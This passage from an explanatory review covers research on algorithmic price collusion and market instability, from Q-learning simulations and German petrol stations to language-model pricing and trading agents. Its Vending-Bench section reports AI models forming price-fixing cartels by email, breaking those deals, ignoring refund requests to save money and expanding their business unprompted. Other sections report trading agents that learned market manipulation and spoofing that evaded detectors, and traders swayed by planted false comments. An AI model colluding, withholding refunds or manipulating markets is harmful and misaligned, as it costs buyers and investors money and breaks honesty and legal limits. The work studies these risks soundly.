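A bias that keeps profits high in trading could do the same in pricing, and several economists suspect that it explains much of what Calvano and colleagues found. After charging £8 against a rival's £8, a Q-learning shop corrects only its table entry for £8. A shop that knew its demand formula could also work out that £6.50 would have earned £40.50, and correct that entry too. According to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes simulated Q-learning programs and found evidence that correcting one entry at a time is the root cause of the high prices. The programs had no memory of past prices, so they could not have been punishing each other. A real shop doesn't know its demand formula either, although it usually knows that a lower price sells more.

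Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin reached a similar view in 2023 with simulated programs that buy and sell stored electricity. They showed that too little experimentation could produce the collusive-looking outcomes in their simulations. *Learning to Charge More* gives a mathematical version of this idea. Q-learning firms that stop experimenting can lock in whatever prices they have reached, and the paper derives conditions under which those prices stay above the benchmark.

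Xu and Zhao (2024) proved in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* that Q-learning programs without memory should eventually reach the competitive outcome in a class of pricing games, provided they keep exploring enough. But the time this takes grows faster than exponentially when δ is high, so the programs could fail to reach that outcome within the lifetime of any real market.

Calvano and colleagues anticipated the objection that the programs had failed to learn. In the setting they examined most closely, about half of the sessions ended with each program playing its best response to the other, and on average the programs gave up only 0.2% of the value they could have obtained. Programs that had failed to learn should have given up more.

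Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested this explanation. They rebuilt the simulated market and saw the same fall and recovery after a forced price cut. After examining the finished programs with learning switched off, they concluded that this pattern alone does not identify punishment as the cause. In their account, the programs' responses deter only a price cut that no profit-maximiser would choose. Better cuts would have been profitable, but the programs never tried them. High prices, however, were robust.

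*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026), which appeared a month earlier, takes the opposite view. It argues that Q-learning programs implicitly follow simple penal codes, in which any deviation leads to a set path of retaliation. It also introduces a countermeasure based on this theory, which greatly reduced collusion both for ordinary Q-learning and for a version with a neural network. This is some evidence for the punishment account, though a countermeasure can lower prices even if the theory behind it is wrong. The audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso is more direct evidence, and for now it makes genuine tacit collusion in the original experiment doubtful.

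### Slow learning and realistic programs

With typical settings, the pricing programs of Calvano and colleagues took about 850,000 rounds to settle. A shop that changed its price every hour would need about 97 years. It would also charge random prices for much of the early period, which few managers would tolerate. In 2022, Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel examined how the algorithm works and saw no immediate reason for alarm.

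Profits in the simulation, however, began to rise long before the programs settled, and in financial markets a million rounds might take only days or hours. Firms could also train their programs in advance. Calvano and colleagues tested a version of this by giving each trained program a new opponent. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, so most of what a program had learned was specific to its old opponent. The gain then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, although that could still mean several years for the shop that changes its prices hourly.

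Better programs may learn faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) tested a more advanced class of algorithms in the same simulated market. In some runs, they reached collusive prices much sooner, and each program's strategy was a best response to the other's. The result shows that slow learning isn't an inherent limit, but it is weaker evidence of how often collusion would occur, since the other runs did not reach this outcome.

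Nobody knows how closely any of this matches the software that firms use. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that most experiments on algorithmic collusion use Q-learning, although there is no evidence that it is particularly common in commercial pricing.

People can also disrupt collusion between algorithms. In the experiment reported in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), human participants chose whether to use a pricing algorithm. Prices were higher at first among those who could delegate all their pricing decisions, but fell in later games. Some participants repeatedly overrode the algorithm and others deliberately undercut it, which made it less attractive to adopt. The experiment produced only limited evidence that algorithms raise prices when people choose whether to use them. This result is least reassuring where supervision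 is nominal, because the participants were paying attention, whereas a supervisor who seldom looks at the prices will not override them or notice a chance to undercut.

### Whether the cause matters to the buyer

A customer who pays £60 for something that costs £20 to make is equally badly off whether the sellers' programs have learned to punish price cuts or have failed to learn that price cuts are profitable. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* reports this argument as one reason some researchers apply the word "collusion" to any price above the benchmark.

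The cause of high prices still affects how long they last. Calvano and colleagues reasoned that firms would soon replace a program that fell far short of maximising profit. If so, high prices caused by failed learning are fragile, because one firm with a better program could profit by undercutting the rest. An extension of Dou and colleagues' trading experiment gives a reason to doubt this. The programs also chose how sophisticated their own learning would be, and they tended to choose less advanced versions. One speculator could have gained by upgrading alone, but if all of them had upgraded, they would have competed away the profit.

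The cause of high prices also matters for the choice of remedy. Stopping programs from retaliating would lower prices that depend on retaliation, but might do nothing about programs that never try a lower price. Those programs may need to experiment more, or to face a competitor that undercuts them, to learn that a lower price can be more profitable.

### German petrol stations

The best field evidence on learning software comes from German petrol stations. Since August 2013, they have had to report every price change in real time to a public authority, which passes the data on to apps and websites. Drivers can use the data to find the cheapest station nearby, and competitors' software can use it to track prices. Pricing programs that learn from data became widely available in 2017. According to Clark and Ershov, the developers say that a large majority of users let the programs run without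 human intervention.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened next. No public record shows which stations use the software, so they inferred it from how stations set prices. According to Clark and Ershov, two of the four researchers, they measured how many times a day a station changed its price, how quickly it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to shocks in crude oil prices and local weather. For each measure, they identified the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. If at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

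Adopters might have raised their margins anyway, for instance because they had more ambitious managers, so Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters may subsidise new software for all its stations, and conditions at any one station presumably don't drive that decision. The method would still mislead if headquarters changed its pricing policy at the same time for other reasons.

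On average, adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. Stations with no local competitor saw no increase, even though software that only predicted demand better should have helped them too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted. Clark and Ershov put that increase at almost 40% compared with markets where no station had adopted. Ershov gave a lower figure of 30% in a 2024 webinar for MSI, a marketing research institute, so the exact size of the increase is less certain than the pattern.

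Where all stations had adopted the software, a station also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a rise. In a January 2021 draft of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that margins in two-station markets began to increase only about a year after both stations had adopted. They took the delay as a sign that the programs had gradually learned not to compete. A year of hourly prices is 8,760 rounds, about 1% of what the programs in the simulation needed. If learning explains the delay, the commercial software either learns far faster than plain Q-learning or starts with a lot of knowledge. Clark and Ershov say that such programs first train on past data, which makes the second possibility plausible.

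The study cannot show what the programs had learned, or whether the threat of a matching cut kept prices up. A fixed rule to match any lower price would produce much the same reactions. The researchers also did not know which supplier each station used. Harrington (2024) reports that many German stations adopted pricing software from one company, a2i Systems, so some of the competing programs may have come from the same source. That would make the market a weaker test of whether independent programs learn to collude. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anti-competitive conduct by any of the firms involved.

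### Fast and slow online shops

Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay documented that some online sellers of medicines can change their prices much more often than others and react automatically to slower rivals. In their model, simple pricing rules of this kind raise prices without any learning, punishment or collusion.

The two shops show why. Suppose one updates its price once a week and the other every hour. Whatever price p the slow shop chooses, the fast one will answer with its own best price, (18 + p)/4. The slow shop knows this, so its weekly choice maximises

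(p − 2)(14 − 2p + (18 + p)/4),

which gives a price of about £6.29. The fast shop then charges about £6.07. Both prices are above the £6 benchmark, and both shops earn more than £32 a day. Cutting the price is less attractive to the slow shop because it can no longer win customers from a rival that has yet to react. The fast shop has no need to threaten anything, since undercutting slightly is simply the most profitable response.

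The price increase in this example is small, but a fixed formula is enough to produce it. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, cite Brown and MacKay and a 2022 study by Leon Musolff as finding that such repricing rules, which generally cannot learn, can lead to higher prices. This kind of evidence shows that automation can raise prices, but not that sellers' programs have learned to collude. A regulator who looked only for retaliation would miss the effect.

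### Rent-setting software

Calder-Wang and Kim studied American rental housing, where many landlords use software that recommends rents. They used press releases, archived web pages and social media profiles to identify which management companies had adopted it, and combined this with data on rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the apartment buildings in their data used such software. After a 2017 merger, RealPage owned almost all of it.

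Some of their findings favour the software. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings that used it charged lower rents and had fewer empty flats than comparable buildings. In the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged higher rents and had more empty flats. Landlords who respond quickly to the market would produce the first pattern, but coordinated landlords would have no reason to cut rents below everyone else's in a slump.

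The second pattern is ambiguous, because both quick responses and coordination would raise rents in a boom. To distinguish between these explanations, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters in ten cities choose between buildings. They then tested whether the rents were better explained by assuming that each landlord maximised its own profit or that all users of the same software maximised their joint profit. Before the merger, the joint-profit assumption fitted better for users of each of the two main products. They found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different products.

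Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added an average of $25 a month to the rent of each flat in 2019. They put the total for 4.2 million flats at about $1.5 billion a year, although multiplying their figures gives about $1.3 billion. The White House Council of Economic Advisers also tried to isolate the effect of coordination in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024). Its estimates were much higher, at roughly $70 a month and $3.8 billion in 2023, according to Bisnow's *Rent-Setting Algorithms Added $3.8B To Tenants' Bills In 2023*. The two studies cover different years and use different methods, so the true cost is still quite uncertain.

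Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol explain in a PYMNTS article why the smaller number is plausible. A landlord who raises the rent loses tenants to other buildings only if those buildings have room. When most flats are full, competitors can take few extra tenants, so landlords already face little competition and have little to gain from coordinating.

Calder-Wang and Kim did not have access to the software, and they say they cannot explain how coordination arises or judge whether it is legal. Their test also depends on the model of how renters choose. Even if the result is right, it concerns landlords who take recommendations from a shared supplier, which is a different route to high prices from the one in the simulations, where separate programs learned on their own. The US government challenged the use of a shared supplier in an antitrust case that was settled in 2025.

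Rents may also have risen without collusion, because a landlord who learns from pooled data that demand is strong may raise the rent independently. In the preliminary study *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) examine how much of the rent increase this could explain. They calculate what landlords' costs would have to be for the observed rents to be consistent with ordinary competition, whatever information the landlords shared. If the rents are too high for any believable level of costs, shared information alone cannot explain them, and some threat of future retaliation becomes the more likely cause.

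## Collusion by language-model pricing agents

Unlike a Q-learning program, a language model needs no long training in the market. It has already learned from text that includes textbook accounts of pricing and competition, so a shop can use it right away. Slow learning is therefore no longer an obstacle to collusion. The shopkeeper describes the goal in ordinary words and the model works out how to pursue it, so the wording of the instruction can change the price.

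### Two instructions and two price levels

Research on collusion by language-model pricing agents began with *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). The study replaced the Q-learning programs in Calvano and colleagues' two-firm market with the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The competitive price in this market is 1.47, and the monopoly price is about 1.92. In each round, an agent received both firms' past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous round. It did not receive the demand formula and could not send messages. Its instructions did not mention collusion or retaliation.

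The researchers wrote two versions of the instructions, P1 and P2. Both made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agent to explore different strategies. P1 added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". P2 allowed risky or aggressive experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". The researchers tested each version in 21 runs of 300 rounds each.

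Over the last 50 rounds, P2 agents charged an average of 1.69, about 15% above the competitive benchmark. P1 agents charged substantially more, sometimes more than the monopoly price, and their combined profits were close to the monopoly level. A manager could write either prompt sentence without thinking about competitors, and a supervisor who read both would probably object to neither.

P2's extra sentence gave the agents no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked fresh P1 agents whether pricing below the competitor would sell more units, all 20 said yes. The sentence seems to have changed what the agents emphasised. Such effects are hard to predict. In theory, firms that care less about the future should collude less, but when the researchers added an instruction to P2 to prefer earlier profit to later profit, the average price hardly changed and the agents' notes mentioned price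 wars more often.

The wording of the instructions also mattered when the agents were buyers. In a simulated auction, agents told that lower bids mean higher profits often bid well below what the item was worth to them, at the seller's expense. Agents bid almost the full value when told that higher bids win more often.

Later models show the same tendency to varying degrees. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues ran P1 on GPT-5.2, and the average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated both versions with the cheaper DeepSeek-V3.1. P1 again produced higher prices than P2, but only the P1 average was above the competitive benchmark, while the P2 average fell below it.

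### Price wars in the agents' notes

Fish and colleagues looked for the cause in the plans the agents wrote. Of 88,419 sentences in the plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of the sentences about avoiding a price war came from P1 agents.

That is a tiny share of the text, and a model's stated reasons may have little to do with the price it sets. To test this, the researchers rewound the simulation to an early round, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. Prices rose by an average of 0.039, a little under a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount. The plans therefore affect prices, but worry about price wars explains only part of the increase.

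Agents also tended to follow a rival's price up or down in the next round, and P1 agents did so more strongly. The researchers consider this consistent with reward and punishment, but it is also consistent with ordinary competition. In the two-shop market from the first section, a shop that cares only about today's profit lowers its price by 25p when its rival cuts by £1.

### Differences in patience and data

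Real competitors are unlikely to use the same model with the same instructions and data. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether prices stay high when firms differ in these ways. It used a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1 in the same simulated market. Each pairing had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds, and a run ended early if the firms' prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 consecutive rounds.

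The researchers set each agent's patience by writing a discount factor into its instructions. Two patient agents (δ = 0.95) settled at a price of 1.80, which is 22% above the benchmark, and two agents that gave future profits no weight (δ = 0) settled at 1.47. When one of each kind competed, the average price was 1.62, or 10% above the benchmark. In theory, a firm that ignores the future should always undercut, so the mixed pair should not have colluded at all. Their average price was lower than the patient pair's, as the theory predicts, but the drop was smaller than predicted.

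Unequal data had a larger effect. One agent could see its rival's past prices and the other could see only its own results, and the average price fell to 1.58, 7% above the benchmark. The reason is that retaliation deters a price cut only if the rival notices it. If the rival notices with probability ρ, the condition for collusion from the last section becomes

δ ≥ (π_D − π_M)/[π_D − π_M + ρ(π_M − π_N)].

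For the two shops, the threshold rises from about 0.53 when the rival notices every price cut to 0.69 when it notices half. In one typical run, the agent without data held its price at 1.60 and did not respond when its rival tried charging more. The rival then settled at 1.55 and took some of that agent's customers.

Collusion looked less fragile when Keppo and colleagues repeated these tests with GPT-5-mini, a more capable model, in five runs each. Prices were 57% above the benchmark for two patient agents, 36% with unequal patience and 42% with unequal data. Differences in patience or data still lowered prices, but buyers remained far worse off than under competition. The 57% increase corresponds to a price of 2.31, well above the monopoly price. At that price, the demand formula implies that each firm earns only about 7% more than at the benchmark, so the agents were harming buyers a lot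 for little extra profit.

### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of patient DeepSeek agents from two to five. They reported prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. These percentages all use 1.47 as the competitive price, which is correct only for two sellers. The competitive price is lower with more sellers. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, puts it at 1.33 for four, and the same demand formula gives 1.37 for three and 1.31 for five.

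| Sellers | Price | Reported increase | Correct benchmark | Corrected increase | Average rounds to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% | 208 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% | 542 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% | Did not settle |

The price of 2.00 with three sellers is the monopoly price for that market. The figure for five sellers is an average of the lowest price in the final round, so the typical price was higher. Adding a fourth and fifth seller made coordination slower and less complete, as economists would expect, but the experiment does not show that five sellers are enough to restore competition.

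### Mixing different kinds of agent

In another test, Keppo and colleagues trained two Q-learning programs against each other and then replaced one with a language model. None of the 20 runs settled. The lowest price in the final round averaged 2% above the benchmark when the Q-learning program had stopped learning and 8% above when it was still learning.

In these runs, the language model would hold its price steady, at 1.59 for example, and write that this would encourage cooperation. This works only if the rival responds by holding steady too. The Q-learning program instead looked up the last pair of prices in its table and charged whatever price had the highest entry, so its price jumped around. The language model treated the program's lower prices as undercutting and cut its own price to 1.51.

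Keppo and colleagues attribute the failure to the difference between the two algorithms, but the algorithms' unfamiliarity with each other may explain much of it. The programs that Calvano and colleagues trained also lost most of their collusive profit at first when they met new opponents, even opponents of the same kind. A thousand rounds would give a Q-learning program little time to adapt to a language model.

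Mixing language models is a less reliable safeguard. A 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter one took more than twice as long to settle on a price as two of the larger models, but the price was almost the same. In September 2026, Lee tested newer models, using the cheapest from each of four companies with reasoning at its lowest setting. Each market had four agents, and Lee ran each combination of models 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. The table uses the profit-gain measure from the last section, where 100% is perfect collusion.

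| Agents in the market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% |
| Four GPT | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% |
| One of each | 2% |

In most of the GPT runs, prices rose so far above the monopoly level that many customers bought nothing, so the negative figure does not mean that buyers did well. The average gain was 31% across all the mixed markets and 40% in markets where every seller used the same model, a difference that was not statistically significant.

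Lee traces the high prices to the agents' opening prices and to when they stop adjusting them. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. They cut their prices for about 30 rounds and then mostly kept them unchanged. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini agents lowered their price in the next round only 22% of the time and Claude agents 18%. DeepSeek agents could therefore charge a few cents less than Gemini agents and earn more.

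This looks more like the failed learning described in the last section than tacit collusion, because agents that rarely retaliate do little to deter undercutting. It also suggests that a better pricing program could end the high prices in some of these markets. The result may not hold for larger models with reasoning switched on, and GPT-4's notes about price wars point to a different mechanism.

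### Price-fixing by email

In all these experiments, the agents could respond only to prices. Agents that can send messages can also make explicit agreements, as ordinary cartels do. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models for safety, studies such agreements in Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a language model runs a vending-machine business for a year. In the competitive version, called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location.

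Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, organised a cartel of all four competitors. According to Claude World, they agreed to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. When one rival ran short of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it goods at markups of 22% to 75%. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less often than its predecessors. The improvement did not last with Claude Fable 5, which formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, according to NeuronFeed. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Fable 5 was the only one of three models in the Arena to initiate price collusion.

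The July 2026 test put Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in competition and let them email one another under pseudonyms. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026) reports that Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Across all the runs, Opus 5 broke 11 such agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 also set up as a wholesaler without being instructed to, and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

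TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and a division of products. Over six runs, Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds, while Sol paid $655. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

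The unpaid refunds directly cost customers money. The cost of the cartels is less clear because the number of agreements does not show how much more customers paid or for how long. Cartels whose members keep cheating may not hold prices up for long. The tests show that a general instruction to make money can lead a model to propose a cartel without any hint from the deployer.

### From simulations to real shops

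Vending-Bench gives models unusual incentives. The notes on Anthropic's testing in *Andon Labs* quote an Arena prompt, used for an earlier Claude model, that threatened underperforming agents with shutdown, which few shops would do. Models may also recognise a simulation and behave as they would in a game, and Claude World reported that Opus 4.6 seemed to do so. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs replied that nobody has established that a model can tell a simulation from real business as reliably as people can tell a video game from real life. That is a reason for caution with real deployments, but it does not show that a model would behave the same way in a simulation and in real business.

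The pricing experiments have a different weakness, which is that they use a handful of sellers, one product each, constant costs and a demand formula that barely changes. Prices stayed high when Fish and colleagues added small random shocks or products of unequal quality, but neither test was nearly as complex as a shop with thousands of products and suppliers who change their terms. The simulated market is also well known among economists, so a model's training data may include descriptions of it. Keppo and colleagues changed the usual numbers in their preliminary checks to rule out memorised answers, but kept the usual ones in the main experiments.

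Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, as recent adopters of generative AI for pricing. But no field study comparable to the one on German petrol stations has yet shown how language-model agents affect prices.

Real markets could fare worse than the experiments suggest because many sellers may rent the same few models. In Lee's experiment, any two sellers using Gemini opened at exactly 3.00 without communicating, and in four of the 20 Gemini-only runs the price settled at that level. Sharing a model gave them a common starting point, which human competitors would normally have to find by talking or by trial and error. Using different suppliers does not guarantee lower prices, since the mixture of Gemini and Claude had the highest profit gain of all. Sellers may also share instructions. Fish and colleagues point out that OpenAI's store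 for customised chatbots already offers several for pricing. If many competitors adopted the same one, a sentence in its instructions like the one in P1 could raise prices across a whole market, even though none of the sellers had written it.

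## Coordinated manipulation, correlated trading and sudden crashes

Shops that rent the same language model may start with the same price, resulting in a high price that lasts. Traders that rent the same model may sell the same share at the same moment. This can cause a sudden price swing, because every trade moves a price that other agents are watching.

Trading agents could make a market unstable in three ways. They could learn to push a price up or down together because it is profitable, which is coordinated manipulation. They could trade the same way at the same time without coordinating, because they share models, data or instructions, which is correlated behaviour. They could also react to one another's trades in a loop, turning a small fall into a large one. A real crash may involve all three, but the evidence for each is quite different. A price swing imposes an external cost only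 when it has further effects, such as forced sales that leave assets with owners who use them less well.

### Pushing a price up and selling together

In Dou, Goldstein and Ji's trading experiment, simulated speculators earned extra profit by trading less aggressively. These programs only reacted to past results, which Goldstein calls "reactive Q-learning". A planning program can also predict that buying today will raise tomorrow's price and that the higher price will attract other buyers.

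*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou et al., 2026) simulates a market in which planning programs trade alongside trend-followers and arbitrageurs. Trend-followers buy after the price rises and sell after it falls. Arbitrageurs trade against any mispricing, but limited funds keep them from stopping every bubble.

An example shows where the profit comes from. Suppose a share is worth £10, and every net purchase of 1,000 shares by these traders raises the price by 10p. Trend-followers buy 2,000 shares for every 10p the price rose in the previous round and sell 2,000 for every 10p it fell, but they can afford only 4,000 in total. Everyone trades at the round's final price.

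| Round | Trades | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two agents buy 1,000 shares each | £10.20 |
| 2 | Trend-followers buy 4,000 | £10.60 |
| 3 | The two agents sell 1,000 each | £10.40 |
| 4 | Trend-followers sell 4,000 | £10.00 |

Each agent makes 20p a share, or £200. The trend-followers lose 60p a share, or £2,400, which is six times what the two agents earn together. The remaining £2,000 goes to whoever was on the other side of the trades.

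The plan is hard to keep to because, once the price reaches £10.60, each agent would like to sell before the other. An agent that sells alone gets £10.50 and makes £300. The 10p fall then prompts trend-followers to sell 2,000 shares, so the agent that waited sells at £10.20 and makes nothing. Dou calls this problem time inconsistency. He also notes that punishment is weak when no large bubble has formed, presumably because there is little profit to take away from an agent that didn't do its share of the buying.

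The planning programs overcame both obstacles without communicating. They used a more elaborate version of the price-trigger strategy from the earlier experiment, in which an unexpected price sets off a spell of aggressive trading. In Goldstein's account, after a real increase in the asset's value, they drive the price well above the new value and then sell until it falls back to that value. Reactive programs did not do this. In slides for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) described the final fall in price as a "crash-like reversal". According to Dou, the planning programs settled on these destabilising strategies when trend-following was strong.

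The idea is much older than AI. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) credits De Long, Shleifer and colleagues with showing that rational speculators may amplify the trades of trend-followers. It derives a similar result for learning agents that trade against an automated market maker, a program that sets prices by formula. Dou, Goldstein and Ji add that several programs can learn to do this together, which Goldstein says has been thought difficult for people unless they communicate.

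The result depends heavily on the trend-followers. Real trend-followers that lost £2,400 every time might change their rule or run out of money, and the agents would then have nobody to sell to, though new trend-followers might replace them. As with the earlier experiment, nobody knows how closely the programs resemble those that trading firms use.

A single agent can also learn to manipulate a market. In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (2020), an agent in a simulated market bought heavily, pushed the price above the share's value, and exploited other traders who expected the rise to continue. The agent learned this strategy only when its own trades moved the price. It did not discover the strategy in a backtest, which replays a fixed series of past prices. Backtesting is a common way to check a trading program before use, but a supervisor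 relying on this backtest would not have seen what the agent might learn in a live market.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes another experiment, a 2023 study by Shearer and colleagues, in which an agent trained to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, a published figure that other contracts use to set payments. It also covers work by Wang and Wellman on spoofing, which means placing orders with no intention of trading in order to mislead others. They found that spoofing could be adapted to evade successively better detectors, but became less effective each time. Detection can therefore reduce the damage even if some manipulation gets through.

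Prices can also stay too high without anyone planning to sell at the top. *The Invisible Handshake* (2025) models two learning agents, one that controls how strongly trades move the price and one that chooses how much to trade. Between them they own some of the asset, so they share an interest in a higher price even though each learns separately. The price can then remain above the level that news about the asset's value would justify. This is a lasting distortion rather than a crash, but it would still mislead people who rely on the price.

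### Agents that act alike

Agents can behave in correlated ways without any strategy to do so. Suppose N agents each decide how much to buy or sell, and each decision has mean zero and variance σ² (the average squared distance from the mean). If the decisions are independent, one agent's mistaken purchase tends to offset another's mistaken sale, but if the agents share a model or a news feed, their mistakes tend to go the same way.

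Let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' decisions, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The variance of the average decision is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

Var(average) = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²]/N² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

As the number of agents N grows, (1 − ρ)/N shrinks towards zero but ρ stays the same, so the variance can never fall below ρσ². With 100 agents and ρ = 0.3, the variance is 0.307σ², compared with 0.01σ² if their decisions were independent.

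If each agent typically buys or sells 1,000 shares, 100 independent agents produce a typical imbalance of 10,000 shares between buying and selling. If the correlation between agents' orders is ρ = 0.3, the imbalance is about 55,000 shares. The correlated agents' orders offset each other only as much as those of just over three independent agents would.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to study language-model traders. It first sets aside the part of each decision that corrects a wrong price. If a share trades at $100 and an agent's information suggests it is worth $120, the part of the agent's order that responds to the $20 gap is helpful, and does no harm if every agent does the same. The paper applies the formula to the rest of the decision, which may come from recent price trends, market stories or the agent's remaining cash.

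Seven models each responded to 64 trading scenarios. The variance of the remainder was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of models would reduce it only to 0.010, about half. The correlation was higher between models that scored higher on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. A market whose traders use models from several companies may therefore be less diverse than it looks.

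This finding is suggestive but not strong, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so the study has much less evidence than 21 independent observations would provide. Higher correlation also doesn't always raise the floor, because better models may make smaller errors. If ρ rises from 0.3 to 0.5 while σ² falls by half, the floor drops from 0.3 to 0.25 times the original variance.

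Ross and colleagues then placed language-model traders in a simulated market for one share, alongside noise traders. The share's value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and each agent received a slightly inaccurate signal of the value. The more language models in the market, the more closely the price followed the value. When all the traders were language models, the average gap between price and value was 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model. The model that traded most aggressively on mispricing did best.

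In another version, every agent also received eight comments each round, all saying that the value signal was 25% to 30% too high. With only language models trading, the price was five to seven times as far from the value as it was with only noise traders. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were harmless.

The false comments told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the test partly measured how readily they followed bad advice. The test also had no human traders for comparison, and people can be just as gullible. Wang and Saxena (2026) recall in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* that a fake press release in 2000 cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes.

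Wang and Saxena gave three newer language models that press release and an invented headline, and all three sold their entire holding. The researchers then simulated a market in which hundreds of agents made the same decisions. With 400 agents, a single false headline caused a crash in every run. Each agent sold everything in one order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle, so buyers had no time to respond. Human traders who believed the same headline would have read it at different times.

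### Agents that react to one another

A feedback loop can turn even a modest sale into a crash. Suppose every 1% fall in price leads agents to sell enough to lower the price by a further r%. The first 1% fall leads to a fall of r%, which leads to another of r²%, and so on. If r is less than 1, the total is

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r).

With r = 0.5, the price ends up 2% lower, and with r = 0.9, 10% lower. If r is 1 or more, the fall continues until something outside the loop stops it, such as new buyers, an exchange's trading halt, or sellers having nothing left to sell. The trend-followers in the earlier example had r = 2, and only their lack of money kept the bubble small.

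Feedback loops can include agents with different strategies. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a market in which some agents imitate recent trends while others trade on an asset's underlying value. The imitators drive the price up in the short run and the value traders eventually push it back down, which can produce one bubble after another. A mix of strategies doesn't by itself make a market stable if one group reacts much faster than the other.

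Market makers, who offer to buy and sell at all times and earn the gap between the two prices, can break the loop by buying when others sell, or make it worse by leaving. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* derives a threshold of stress beyond which market making collapses. The model also has a range in which the outcome depends on whether the market has already collapsed. After a collapse, market makers come back only when conditions are clearly better than they were at the threshold.

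Wang and Saxena also simulated a crash as deep as the one in May 2010. The price fell by 9.2% without language-model agents and by 17.3% with 400 agents using a model that sells when prices fall. In the simple loop above, this increase would correspond to an r of about 0.47. The simulation shows what could happen if many agents sold in response to falling prices, but the size of the effect depends on how many agents there are and how much money they control relative to everyone else.

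### The Flash Crash of 2010

A flash crash is a very fast fall in price that news about value does not explain and that largely reverses within minutes or hours. The best-documented one involving automated traders took place on 6 May 2010. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published the official account that September in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

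Share prices had been falling for much of the day because of worries about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

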